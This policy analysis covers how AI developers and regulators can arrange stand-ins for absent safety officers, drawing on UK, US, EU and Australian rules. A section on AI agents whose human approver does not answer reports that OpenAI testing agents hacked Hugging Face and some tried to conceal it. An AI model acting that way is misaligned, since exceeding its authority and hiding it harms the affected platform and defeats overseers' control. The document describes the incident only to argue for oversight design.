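Agencies must follow minimum practices, such as testing before use, for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The officer may waive a practice for a particular system after a written risk assessment, must certify every waiver each year, and may revoke one at any time. The officer may not delegate this responsibility to anyone lower down. While the post is vacant, no subordinate can grant a new waiver, which is safe because the agency must either meet the standard or stop using the system. The vacancy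 is also unsafe, because no subordinate can revoke an existing waiver that has turned out to be dangerous. An acting officer presumably could revoke it, and perhaps the agency head could too, since the ban covers only delegation downwards.

A better rule could still let only the officer grant a waiver, but allow any of several officials to suspend one until the officer or a successor had reviewed it.

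Public records suggest that the notice requirement has not produced quick or visible replacements. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated in October 2026, lists the person in charge of AI as unknown at six of 26 federal bodies and as acting at seven others. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which agencies must now use in place of "AI" under an executive order of September 2026.) Some of the posts listed as unknown may be filled, because agencies send their notices to OMB and journalists have to work out who holds the other posts from staff pages and LinkedIn. Still, the State Department's acting officer had held the role since January 2025, about 21 months. The post at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had no publicly known holder 20 months after its first officer resigned.

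Combining the role with another post seems to be part of the problem. In 2025 FedScoop reported that several departmental chief information officers had also taken on the AI duties. This saves a salary and gives the officer control over the relevant systems, but when the officer leaves, the successor may inherit only the better-known job. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Housing and Urban Development each lost an official who held both roles. Each has a new chief information officer, permanent or acting, but GovCIO Media could not establish whether either had also taken over AI. A company whose head of security is also its safety officer could face the same confusion.

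### Whether the law should prescribe cover

The best argument for leaving cover out of the law is that these laws hold the company responsible. An employee's illness does not excuse a missed deadline, so a sensible company will arrange cover without being required to. Developers are also few and organised very differently. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it. A succession rule designed around one company's risk department might not suit OpenAI, which divides responsibilities between American and Irish companies.

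Detailed rules would also take up regulators' time, because someone would have to check whether each stand-in was qualified, and few people have the expertise to do so. The same experts urged the European Commission to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. They also recommended revising the code regularly, for example every two years. A detailed rule could be out of date for much of the time between revisions, since Anthropic, for one, revises its own policy far more often.

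Small penalties weaken the argument from company liability, however. In New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and $3 million for each later one. Postponing a major launch by a week could easily cost more. A company may care far more about its reputation or lawsuits under other laws, but those risks also depend on someone outside the company finding out that the responsible person was away.

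A more difficult objection is that the American laws discourage companies from writing good plans. California and New York both require a large developer to follow its own framework. If a company promises that a qualified deputy will take over within 12 hours and then fails to provide one, New York's attorney general can seek a penalty. A rival that promises only to "maintain internal governance structures" has almost nothing to breach. Enforceable promises are valuable, but when the law leaves a subject optional, a cautious lawyer would advise the first company to be as vague as its rival.

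Requiring every large developer to describe its cover arrangements would remove much of that incentive. The law could let developers choose their own stand-ins and require them only to publish their rules on succession, powers and time limits for each post. This would be far less demanding than the British regime for senior managers in finance, where the regulator vets many appointments in advance. New York might not need a new statute, since the office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could also adopt the federal 30-day notice and ask developers to report when a senior safety post falls vacant.

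Published rules would also give auditors something to check. Illinois will require independent audits of safety compliance from the start of 2027 under SB 315, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Disclosure could still become just a list of names, like New York's three contacts. The part about powers is the best protection against this. If a company has to state whether its stand-in may block accounts, delay a release or approve one, readers will easily see when the stand-in can only forward messages.

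## Requiring a vetted stand-in with a time limit

When a British bank's chief risk officer resigns without warning, the bank can appoint a stand-in the same day. The stand-in must be fit for the role, and certain duties must go to another manager whom the regulator has already approved. The bank has 12 weeks to apply for regulatory approval of a replacement. These rules are meant to ensure that cover is planned, qualified and temporary. The bank still chooses the stand-in, but within limits it cannot drop when they become inconvenient.

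The rules are part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the UK introduced for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis exposed serious failures of governance, and extended across the financial sector by 2019. Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, which answer to both regulators. A firm needs approval before it permanently appoints anyone to a "senior management function", such as chief executive, finance chief or chair of the board. The regulator must be satisfied that the candidate is fit and proper for that job.

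### Statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps

Each approved senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. A responsibilities map shows the whole firm's management structure and reporting lines. A few firms told the regulators that the two documents overlap. The PRA kept both in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2025), because one describes a person's duties and the other an organisation. Among firms that the FCA alone regulates, only those in the "Enhanced" category must have a map and handover procedures. This category has about 550 firms, roughly 1% of all firms under the regime, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2025).

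When a manager disappears, the statement shows which duties no longer have an owner, and the map shows who could take them over and whose existing job would conflict with them. At the AI developer in the invented case, the statement for the head of biological-misuse safeguards would list the release signature, the misuse filter and the monitoring alerts. The map would show that the head of product runs the release that needs the signature.

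Both documents are useful only if they are current. The PRA calls them "living documents" and expects firms to amend their own copies as soon as responsibilities change significantly. Since April 2026 firms have had up to six months to send the new versions to the regulator, so the regulator's copy can name someone who left months ago.

Some entries in a statement are "prescribed responsibilities", duties that the regulators require a firm to give to an approved senior manager, such as protecting client assets and preventing financial crime. The holder should be the most senior person in charge of the area. If a firm abolishes a manager's post, it must still give the post's prescribed responsibilities to another approved manager. Few other cover arrangements protect a duty when its owner's post is abolished, although this one does not preserve the staff or budget that went with the duty.

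### Who may stand in, and for how long

The rules on temporary cover are in FCA's *SUP 10C.3A The 12-week rule* (2026), whose current text took effect on April 24, 2026. In effect, the rule suspends the need for approval. For a limited time, the stand-in's work does not count as a senior management function, so the firm does not need permission for that person to do it. Several conditions apply:

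- The stand-in must already be among the firm's "conduct rules staff", the employees who are subject to the regulator's basic standards of behaviour. Almost all staff at a financial firm are.
- The senior manager's absence must be temporary or "reasonably unforeseen".
- The appointment must last less than 12 weeks in any consecutive 12-month period, unless the firm qualifies for an extension.
- The firm must ensure that the stand-in is fit and proper for the role. It may take into account that the person will hold the job only briefly, but the person still needs the skills and knowledge for the duties that they take on.

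If the firm submits a valid and complete application for a replacement before the 12 weeks run out, the stand-in may continue until the FCA decides. The application can be for the stand-in, a permanent successor or an interim manager who will hold the post during the search. If the absent manager comes back first, the cover ends.

Whether an absence was foreseen depends on what the firm knew and when. The rule clearly covers a manager who suddenly falls ill and goes on sick leave, even if nobody yet knows how long the illness will last. It does not cover a manager who retires on a date agreed a year earlier, because the firm had a year to find a successor. In the FCA's view, the firm cannot use the rule even if a manager who has given long notice of resignation has to leave shortly before the end of it because of an unforeseen illness, since the firm already knew she was going.

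Parental leave falls in between. A firm may use the rule when a manager goes on leave at short notice, but it should have systems to identify a replacement at once and, where possible, get that person approved before the leave begins.

The FCA also tells firms to use the rule reasonably, only when they need it, and as rarely and briefly as possible. To do this, a firm should keep an effective, up-to-date succession plan for every approved senior manager, use notice periods to find successors, and apply early with good paperwork. It could also write longer notice periods into senior managers' contracts. A developer could easily do the same. Requiring three months' notice from a head of safeguards would allow time for an ordinary handover in many cases where the departure would otherwise be sudden.

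### Counting the weeks

In one of the FCA's examples of how the limit works, a senior manager leaves and the firm appoints a stand-in, R, who serves for 17 weeks.

| Weeks since R started | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | R begins to cover the role |
| 5 | The firm applies for approval of a candidate |
| 7 | The firm withdraws that application |
| 9 | The firm applies for approval of someone else |
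| 17 | The FCA approves the second candidate |

The total is 5 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 17 weeks, and the firm has broken no rule. No application was pending between weeks 7 and 9, but R was still within the original 12 weeks. When the 12 weeks ended, the second application had been with the FCA for three weeks, so the extension applied. If the firm had made the second application in week 13, it could not have used the extension.

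The extension ends when the firm withdraws the application that supports it. A firm that dropped its only candidate in week 13 would therefore lose its stand-in immediately, and it would be too late to restart the extension by applying for another candidate. This gives firms a reason to apply well before the deadline and to choose candidates carefully.

In the second example, a manager takes extended leave that the firm expected. The firm appoints one stand-in, R1, and after 10 weeks wants to switch to another, R2. It may do so, but R2 can serve for only two weeks because both stand-ins share one 12-week allowance. This prevents a firm from avoiding approval by rotating deputies. The firm also cannot extend the cover by applying in week 11, because the extension is unavailable when the firm foresaw an absence of more than 12 weeks. Given enough warning, it should have had an approved replacement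 ready on the first day of leave.

The extension's one weak point is that the rule sets no final date by which cover must end. If the FCA refuses an application and the case goes to a tribunal, the rule treats the application as undecided until the tribunal and any appeal have finished. The stand-in may be the candidate the FCA refused, and under the rule's wording that person could continue in the meantime. The firm would still have to show that the stand-in was fit and proper, which would be hard after a refusal.

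### Where the prescribed responsibilities go

An unapproved stand-in can run the absent manager's department but cannot take over the manager's prescribed responsibilities. The firm should give those to another of its approved senior managers.

The FCA's 2025 consultation illustrates this with three people. A, who is not an approved manager, covers for B, an approved manager. B's prescribed responsibilities go to C, another approved manager. In the 12th week, the firm applies for A to replace B permanently, and A continues to cover while the regulator decides. If the FCA approves A, the responsibilities can move from C to A.

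This arrangement divides the job by how much vetting each part needs. A keeps the department running from the first day, while C, whom the regulator has already vetted, answers for the most important duties. An AI developer could divide an absent owner's work similarly. A capable colleague who has not been vetted could look after the filter and its analysts, while an executive whom the board had approved in advance for such decisions signed off on releases. However, C may know much less than A about the subject and also has another job, so C could end up signing whatever A recommends.

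Outsiders may never see the split. The firm has to reallocate the responsibilities at once and amend its own documents, but it need not send the regulator a revised statement for C until the next periodic filing after B has been away for 12 weeks. If A has the job by then, the firm need not file one.

Three respondents to the PRA argued that if stand-ins were to be held to the stricter conduct rules for senior managers, they should also be able to hold the responsibilities. The regulators applied the conduct rules in April 2026 but kept the restriction on stand-ins holding the responsibilities. A stand-in is now personally accountable for overseeing the area, and the firm must promptly report any breach of the senior manager rules. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), supervisors already consider how long someone had been in the role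 when judging whether that person took reasonable steps.

### Why the regulators loosened the rule

Before April 2026, a firm had 12 weeks to find a replacement, apply for approval and get it. Firms that responded to a 2023 review largely supported the regime as a whole, but about 40% disagreed that the 12-week rule gave them enough help with changes of senior manager.

Their main complaint was that the law gave the regulators three months, or about 13 weeks, to decide an application, so a firm could apply on the day its manager left and still break the rule because the regulator had not yet decided. Firms in this position asked the regulators to overlook the breach, and the answers varied between the FCA and the PRA and between teams in the same regulator. Firms also disagreed about what "reasonably unforeseen" meant. Compliance Monitor's *Regulators consult to streamline the SMCR* quotes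 the FCA's consultation as reporting that people saw the rule as "particularly inefficient".

Many respondents wanted six months instead of 12 weeks, and some wanted to use the rule in more situations. The regulators gave firms 12 weeks to apply and stopped counting the time the decision takes. Some firms, especially smaller ones, still asked the PRA for 24 to 26 weeks to complete recruitment. The PRA refused because a longer period could seem normal over time and weaken succession planning. It did add an example for managers who leave over poor performance or are sent home during their notice because they are joining a competitor. In its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the FCA similarly kept the 12 weeks because it did not want people to perform senior roles for long periods without approval.

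The reform makes the length of unapproved cover depend on how fast the regulators work. If a regulator took the full three months the law allows, a firm that applied on the last possible day could have an unapproved stand-in for about 25 weeks. In practice the period should be shorter. The FCA decides 99.7% of applications within three months and 94.7% within two, and the PRA cut its median time from 62 days to 28 in the year to February 2026. But the FCA had about 2,800 open applications at the start of 2022, compared with about 800 in mid-2025. A similar backlog would now lengthen temporary cover through no fault of the firms.

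National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports that the regulators published plans on October 22, 2026, to go further and give firms 18 weeks to apply. The FCA would also replace the "reasonably unforeseen" test with a more flexible "reasonable use" test, while the PRA would keep the existing one, so a bank could face different tests for different roles. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) reports that the FCA has asked whether it should keep the old test for its own roles at such firms, so that they can follow a single test.

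The extra six weeks would lengthen the longest ordinary period of cover by only about two weeks, from about 25 to about 27, because the government also plans to cut the time for decisions from three months to two. Other proposals could matter more. For some posts, including the head of internal audit and the chair of the board's risk committee, firms would do the vetting themselves and notify the regulator instead of asking for approval. The FCA would also drop most of its prescribed responsibilities, leaving fewer duties that an unapproved stand-in may not hold. Chief executives, chief risk officers and chief operations officers would still need approval, the last because of risks from AI and cyber incidents. The consultation closes on January 22, 2027. If Parliament passes the necessary bill, the changes should take effect in the second half of that year.

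Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports warnings from lawyers that the lighter vetting, which relies on company-led notification, could let in unsuitable people.

### Radiation, pathogens and medicines

A US hospital that uses radioactive material must have a radiation safety officer, who runs its radiation protection programme. Under the 2025 text of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for medical licensees, 10 CFR 35.24, a hospital may use a temporary officer for up to 60 days each year, without having to prove that the permanent officer's absence was unexpected. The temporary officer must either be qualified to hold the post permanently or be an "authorized user", typically a physician whom the licence allows to use the material.

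The hospital must give the temporary officer the same authority as the permanent one, along with enough time, resources and independence to identify problems and stop unsafe operations. The temporary officer must also agree in writing to take responsibility for the programme. A hospital with several types of treatment may appoint several temporary officers at once, so that someone qualified oversees each type. The hospital must notify the Commission within 30 days of using a temporary officer.

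American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must have a "responsible official" who ensures that they follow the federal rules. The 2025 text of 42 CFR Part 73 allows a laboratory to designate one or more alternates to act when the official is absent. The government vets alternates in advance, including through a security risk assessment, and their names are on the laboratory's registration, so they can take over within minutes. They have no fixed time limit. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't require laboratories to have alternates. A laboratory that loses its official must tell the government immediately, and it may keep or use the pathogens only if it appoints another vetted person.

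In the EU, a company that sells medicines must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. Pharmacovigilance means watching for harmful effects after a medicine is on the market, a continuing duty much like monitoring an AI model for misuse. Commission Implementing Regulation 520/2012 requires the company to describe its back-up arrangements in a master file, which regulators can ask to see. Under the European Medicines Agency's guidance, people should be able to reach the back-up through the qualified person's contact details, so someone reporting a dangerous reaction does not need to know who is on duty. The qualified person should also make sure the back-up has all the necessary information. The rules set no time limit for the back-up, but the company must still have a qualified person permanently.

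Australia's regime is closest to the British one, and some respondents to the FCA called it comparable. Under the Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023, larger banks, insurers and pension funds give the regulators an accountability statement for each senior executive and an accountability map of the whole firm. The regulators register executives rather than approve them on merit, so the firm does most of the vetting. As enacted, the law allows a person to fill a temporary or unforeseen vacancy without registration for up to 90 days (just under 13 weeks), almost the same as the British allowance.

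| Stand-in | Trigger | Qualification | Time limit | Notice to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior manager's stand-in (FCA) | Temporary or reasonably unforeseen absence | Fit and proper, as judged by the firm | Less than 12 weeks in 12 months, longer while an application is pending | No routine notice of the stand-in |
| US temporary radiation safety officer | None specified | Qualified for the permanent post, or an authorized user | 60 days a year | Within 30 days |
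| US alternate responsible official | Official's absence | Vetted by the government in advance | None | Named in the registration beforehand |
| EU back-up for pharmacovigilance | Qualified person's absence | Able to fulfil the role | None | Described in a file open to inspection |
| Australian temporary executive | Temporary or unforeseen vacancy | Suitable, as judged by the firm | 90 days | No registration during that time |

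Time limits are strictest for stand-ins who can start before they are vetted. British and Australian stand-ins can start without a regulator's review, so they may serve only briefly. The pathogen alternate has already passed the government's checks and can stay in the role. AI developers could propose a similar rule to their boards, allowing a stand-in the board vetted in advance to serve longer than one a manager chose at short notice.

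All five arrangements depend on the owner being absent, so none of them covers a conflict of interest or a shortage of staff.

### Clauses for the invented case

An accountability agreement would combine a statement of responsibilities with the terms of cover. The developer, the owner and each stand-in would sign it before anyone fell ill. For the head of biological-misuse safeguards, it might contain these clauses:

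1. The head answers for three duties: signing the adequacy statement before a release, maintaining the misuse filter, and deciding how to respond to monitoring alerts.
2. The incident lead on shift covers the alerts and the filter. The head of cyber-misuse safeguards covers the adequacy statement, followed by the head of security. Nobody who manages the release, or whose bonus depends on its date, may cover any of these duties.
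3. Cover for an urgent alert begins if the head has not acknowledged it within 30 minutes. Cover for the adequacy statement begins when the head reports that she is unavailable, when nobody has been able to reach her for one working day, or when the chair of the board's safety committee finds that she has a conflict of interest.
4. The safety committee checks each stand-in's expertise and access to records before the appointment and once a year afterwards. Each stand-in accepts the role in writing.
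5. The incident lead may block accounts and tighten the filter, but may not loosen it. The stand-in for the adequacy statement may delay or refuse a release immediately. The stand-in may approve one only after reading the test results and the head's notes, and obtaining written advice from a biosecurity specialist who has no stake in the release.
6. Stand-ins may cover the adequacy statement for a combined total of 60 days in any 12 months. If the company has proposed a successor to the safety committee by then, cover may continue until the committee decides, but for no more than 120 days in total. The shift rota for alerts has no end date.
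7. The company tells the safety committee about any cover for the adequacy statement within two working days. If the cover lasts more than 30 days, the company also tells the regulator.
8. The head updates her notes every month, including any doubts about the safeguards. Stand-ins record their decisions and reasons. When the head returns, she may immediately suspend any approval that a stand-in gave.
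9. Stand-ins answer for their own decisions, judged by the time and information they had. The head answers for her notes and for preparing the stand-ins.
10. The company reviews its succession plan for the post every six months and whenever someone named in this agreement changes jobs.

On Tuesday morning, the incident lead would look at the suspicious accounts half an hour after the head failed to respond, and could block them without asking anyone. As soon as the head reported that she was in hospital, responsibility for the adequacy statement would pass to the head of cyber-misuse safeguards. Thursday's release would probably be delayed by several days, because the new signatory would need to read the results and find a specialist. The three-week deputy could help with both tasks but would not have to sign anything.

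Clause 2 gives the most important decision to someone the board has already vetted, an approach adapted from the British treatment of prescribed responsibilities. The written acceptance in clause 4 and the 60 days in clause 6 come from the American radiation rule. The 120-day maximum is stricter than the British rule, which lets cover continue while an application is undecided. A developer's board can decide on a candidate in days, so it has less need for an open-ended extension.

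Clause 6 sets no end date for the alerts because they are an ongoing duty, and nobody would perform it if the incident lead's authority lapsed on day 61.

### Cost, scarce experts and paper deputies

Vetting and paperwork cost money. The FCA estimates that the whole British regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that its latest proposals would cut this by about 53%, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). These figures are a poor guide to the cost of stand-ins, because the regime covers about 139,000 people and the largest quantified saving, £133 million a year, would come from abolishing the certification of staff below the senior managers. Compliance Monitor reports that the changes proposed in 2025, which included the looser 12-week rule, would save each firm an average of only £117 a year.

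An AI developer would need such agreements for perhaps a dozen posts. They would be less of a burden than delays to releases, which a well-prepared stand-in can shorten. The developer in the invented case loses days mainly because nobody else has kept up with the test results.

A shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money. Smaller British firms pressed hardest for more time to recruit, and AI developers also have few experts to choose from. Strict vetting could leave even fewer candidates. One respondent warned the PRA that distinguishing too sharply between people with and without experience as senior managers could create a "closed shop". The PRA replied that it did not expect a brief reference to past experience to discourage firms from promoting new talent.

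Some existing rules make better use of the people available. The FCA lets a firm take into account that a stand-in will serve only briefly. It also accepts that an overseas candidate may do the job from abroad while an application is pending. The radiation rule lets a hospital combine several specialists when no single person can oversee everything. A developer could likewise split a release decision between a biologist who assesses the tests and an executive with the authority to refuse. If it has nobody who can assess the tests, it can still name someone to say no, because refusing a release takes much less expertise than approving one.

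A paper deputy is named in the plan but could not do the job. The company satisfies the auditors by naming a busy executive, who signs the form and never opens the test results. Time limits do not help, since an unprepared stand-in can approve a dangerous model on the first day. British regulators are also poorly placed to notice a paper deputy. The FCA decided not to require firms to report temporary cover routinely because this would significantly increase the burden on them. It expects firms to report a stand-in whose suitability the regulator might reasonably doubt, but a firm with a paper deputy is unlikely to do so. The PRA has said it will monitor the rule for overuse and misuse.

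A deputy who will be personally accountable for decisions made during the cover may refuse to be named without training and access, particularly if the agreement requires a signature. A short notice to the board or regulator, as the American radiation rule requires within 30 days, would also let someone outside the chain of command ask what the stand-in has read. A company can test whether its deputy can do the job by having her do all of it, with the owner's powers and without calling the owner, while the owner takes an ordinary two-week holiday.

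## Stopping the work until a responsible person is present

If a company's only available deputy has never read the test results, it can let her sign off anyway or wait. A stop rule requires the company to wait, so nobody has to argue then about whether a weak stand-in is good enough.

A stop rule protects people from the first minute of an absence. When a company arranges its own cover, a missing safety officer may cost it nothing until something goes wrong, and strangers may then bear much of the harm. Under a stop rule, the company loses sales immediately, which gives the managers who control hiring a reason to train a second person. If one owner is unexpectedly away on 5 of 250 working days a year, or 2%, and the second person is just as reliable, both are away on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of days, or a tenth of a day a year. This assumes that their absences are unrelated, and a single event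 that affects both people would still leave nobody responsible present.

Outsiders can also check a stop rule fairly easily. An inspector needs expertise to judge how good a deputy is, but needs only a reliable duty log to see whether a licensed person was present.

American nuclear plants, European drug manufacturers and British pharmacies all work under such rules.

| Activity | What stops | What may continue | Absence tolerated |
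|---|---|---|---|
| Running a US power reactor | Operation with less than the minimum licensed crew | Monitoring and cooling by the operators still on duty | Typically 2 hours after an unexpected absence, but none at a shift change |
| Selling a batch of medicine in the EU | Release of the batch | Manufacture, testing and storage | None, though the batch can wait |
| Running a UK pharmacy | Sales and dispensing that need a pharmacist's supervision | Sale of general-sale medicines, and handing out checked prescriptions if a pharmacist has authorised it | 2 hours a day in total |

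### Reactor control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), in July 1983, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to NRC guidance, the rule requires a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times, for normal running and for emergencies. A site with one reactor needs two senior operators and two operators while the reactor runs, and one of each while it is shut down. A senior operator must always be in the control room while the reactor runs.

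Each nuclear plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence, allow brief staffing shortages. An old specification held by the NRC for the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin let the crew fall below the minimum size for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, provided the plant acted immediately to restore the minimum.

This tolerance does not allow anyone on shift to leave early. *Q94*, a 2023 licensing exam question for the Salem plant in New Jersey, describes an operator who learns at shift change that his relief cannot come and that no other qualified operator is on site. The correct answer is that he may not leave the post unmanned.

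He cannot stay indefinitely either, so someone has to find a replacement. In another exam exercise, *JPM SRO-A2*, the candidate has two hours to restore the crew and four off-duty operators to choose from. One has drunk alcohol in the past five hours, one would break the limits on working hours, and one is taking medication that affects his work. Only the fourth can come in, and a call list of four people can easily leave just one option at night.

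Reactors need this arrangement because the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and somebody must make sure it stays cool. So the rule protects a continuous duty mainly by keeping the last qualified person at the post, and only secondarily through the threat of a shutdown.

Stopping the work also depends on people noticing that the post is empty. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a lapse at the Byron plant in Illinois in October 1993, when one of its two reactors was at full power. The senior operator in charge of the control room handed over to a foreman for a routine tour. The foreman, then the only senior operator in the room, left to look into an equipment problem. The control room was below its legal minimum staffing for about 22 minutes, and the remaining operators did not realise this until a colleague called and asked for the senior operator. Byron had a qualified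 stand-in and a strict rule, but it lacked a way to make the remaining operators aware that the stand-in had left.

### Batches of medicine

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines for people, a batch of medicine cannot go on sale until a "qualified person" certifies that the company made and checked it in accordance with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The manufacturer must always have at least one qualified person at its disposal. This post is separate from the one responsible for monitoring side effects.

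Under Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, an uncertified batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site. The manufacturer must use physical or electronic barriers to keep it out of saleable stock. Production and testing can continue. The qualified person may rely on colleagues for much of the checking, but only a qualified person can certify the batch.

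The rule has no grace period and hardly needs one, since holding a medicine in quarantine harms nobody unless it is scarce or about to expire. To avoid delays, a manufacturer can employ several qualified persons or contract with one from outside. The directive also lets member states suspend a qualified person once disciplinary proceedings for neglect of duty begin. Release then stops even though that person is present and willing to sign, and most cover arrangements don't provide for this.

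### Pharmacies without their pharmacist

Every UK pharmacy must have a "responsible pharmacist" in charge while it is open. Under *The Medicines (Pharmacies) (Responsible Pharmacist) Regulations 2008*, that person may be away from the premises for at most two hours during business hours. If several pharmacists hold the role on the same day, they share the two hours, so a pharmacy cannot extend the limit by naming a different pharmacist.

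The shop stays open during those two hours. Staff may sell general-sale medicines, such as small packs of paracetamol, and continue assembling and labelling prescriptions. They may not sell stronger "pharmacy" medicines unless a second pharmacist supervises. After two hours, they may not supply any medicine until another responsible pharmacist takes over, according to Knowt's *Responsible Pharmacist*, a set of student notes.

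If a pharmacist is absent and forgot to sign out, another pharmacist can sign in and start a separate record after more than two hours, according to *Responsible Pharmacist*, guidance from Community Pharmacy England, which represents pharmacy owners. AI developers could adopt a similar rule for their release systems, where a departed owner's name can remain in the approval field for weeks.

The list of permitted work has grown. Until this year, a patient collecting a prescription that the pharmacist had already checked and bagged might have had to wait for the pharmacist to return from lunch. Since January 7, 2026, pharmacists have been able to authorise any competent member of the team to hand over such prescriptions, as the National Pharmacy Association explains in webinar slides (NPA, 2026). This change seems sensible because the pharmacist has already made the expert judgment.

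From December 10, pharmacists in Great Britain will be able to authorise registered technicians to prepare, sell and supply medicines, or to supervise others who do so, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Regulator consults on pharmacist standards following new legislation*. The regulator has also asked whether to keep the two-hour limit on pharmacist absence. The NPA, a trade body, wants to keep it and has warned that longer absences could lead to remote supervision, as Independent Community Pharmacist's *NPA warns GPhC against increasing two-hour pharmacist absence rule* reports. If the regulator writes new absence rules, general-sale medicines must stay on sale while the pharmacist is away, under *Responsible pharmacists and superintendent pharmacists*, part of the legislation behind the rules.

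### A release can wait, but a deployed model keeps answering

In the invented case, Thursday's signature resembles the certification of a batch. If the developer waits for the head of biological-misuse safeguards, or for a vetted, time-limited stand-in, it loses some sales and perhaps a few days' lead over a competitor, but its existing users lose nothing.

Delaying a launch until a responsible person is present protects people only if those who want the launch cannot waive the delay. OpenAI's leadership, for example, is allowed to decide without its advisory group. Under a stop rule with a similar exception, leaders would be strongly encouraged to wait but not required to.

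A stop rule is harder to apply to the suspicious accounts, because stopping work when nobody is responsible for monitoring means shutting down the current model. That would cut off the people splitting up questions about a pathogen, but also every other customer, some of whom may be using the model to treat patients or repair a power grid. An incident responder whose only option is to shut the model down will probably hesitate, and a company that expects to suffer from its own rule will look for reasons why it doesn't apply.

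The pharmacy's approach works better here, because it stops the dangerous part and leaves the rest running. The developer might set up these steps in advance:

1. If nobody has acknowledged an urgent alert within 30 minutes, the system suspends the flagged accounts.
2. If no qualified person has been on monitoring duty for two hours, the model refuses detailed questions about pathogens from everyone except customers whom the company has already vetted.
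3. If the gap reaches 12 hours, the company closes new registrations and moves unvetted users to an older, less capable model.
4. The company takes the whole service offline if someone appears to be getting dangerous help and the narrower steps have not stopped it.

The times are guesses, and a developer would need to set them using its own records of how fast misuse unfolds. Two hours is a long time if a user can ask hundreds of questions in it. Legitimate biologists would lose some access for an evening, which is a real but bearable drawback.

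None of these steps should depend on a colleague noticing that the owner is absent. After Byron, the obvious precaution is to have the person on duty confirm every half hour that she is there. A missed confirmation starts the countdown to these steps. The engineers must also build and test the restrictions beforehand, since the absent owner may be the only person who knows how to tighten the filter safely.

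### When an AI agent's approver does not answer

The same problem arises with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a company's file system. An agent's operator often requires a person to approve risky steps. If that person is in hospital, requests for approval go unanswered, and the agent has to wait, give up, ask someone else or carry on.

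On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for how its own models should behave. Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'* reports that if a model can't complete a task without breaking the rules, it should fail the task instead of finding a way around them. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that any breach counts as a failure, even if the task succeeds.

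According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must not continue autonomous work after their authorisation expires, give themselves more access or bypass restrictions. Customers can adjust much of a model's behaviour but cannot switch these requirements off. The rule on expired authorisation comes closest to covering an unanswered request. If an approver does not reply, the agent therefore gains no new permission, but the operator still has to decide how long the agent waits and whom it asks next.

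Stopping a job halfway can leave a mess. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a Microsoft test scenario that checks whether a model halts a file transfer without reversing the finished steps on its own initiative. Moving the files back would be another action that nobody approved, and it could overwrite changes a colleague has made since. Before an agent starts a job that would be dangerous to leave half-finished, such as updating a payroll database, the operator should get approval for both the whole job and a way of backing out.

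Software tools differ in what they do when nobody answers an approval request. As of 2025, GitHub, a service for storing and deploying code, failed a deployment if nobody had approved it within 30 days. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, could save an agent's progress and wait indefinitely. Both are safe while the approver is away. Indefinite waiting becomes risky when the approver returns to 60 old requests and approves them all at once, because the files or customers involved may have changed. Requests should therefore expire, and the agent should describe the current situation when it asks again. For urgent work, the request can pass to a named human stand-in after a few minutes. Another agent should not be able to fill that role unless the operator has allowed it in advance.

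Letting a task fail when no responsible person is present has a downside if the task is itself a safeguard. Suppose the invented developer uses an agent to read its monitoring logs, and the agent must get approval from the head of biological-misuse safeguards before suspending an account. On Tuesday morning it requests approval, gets no reply and correctly does nothing, so the accounts it would have suspended stay open.

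The developer can give the agent a narrow power in advance to suspend flagged accounts for 24 hours and tell the incident lead. The agent then stays within its authority, and a wrongly suspended customer loses access for a day. Letting the agent decide for itself when a rule no longer matters would be a bad remedy. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were testing cybersecurity capabilities hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some tried to conceal it. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called this a "warning shot", Tom's Guide reports.

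It is unknown how well models will follow such rules. Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code. The company planned a revised version for late 2026, to guide development from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Its public consultation questions included how the code should handle several agents working together, where one agent's approval might be mistaken for a person's.

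### Cost, nominal holders and the harm of stopping

A gate decision needs perhaps two or three qualified people, who can take holidays at different times. A continuous duty needs more, because a week has 168 hours. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, without allowing for illness or leave. A large developer can afford that for its monitoring desk, but a small one may have to share a monitoring service or offer a less dangerous product.

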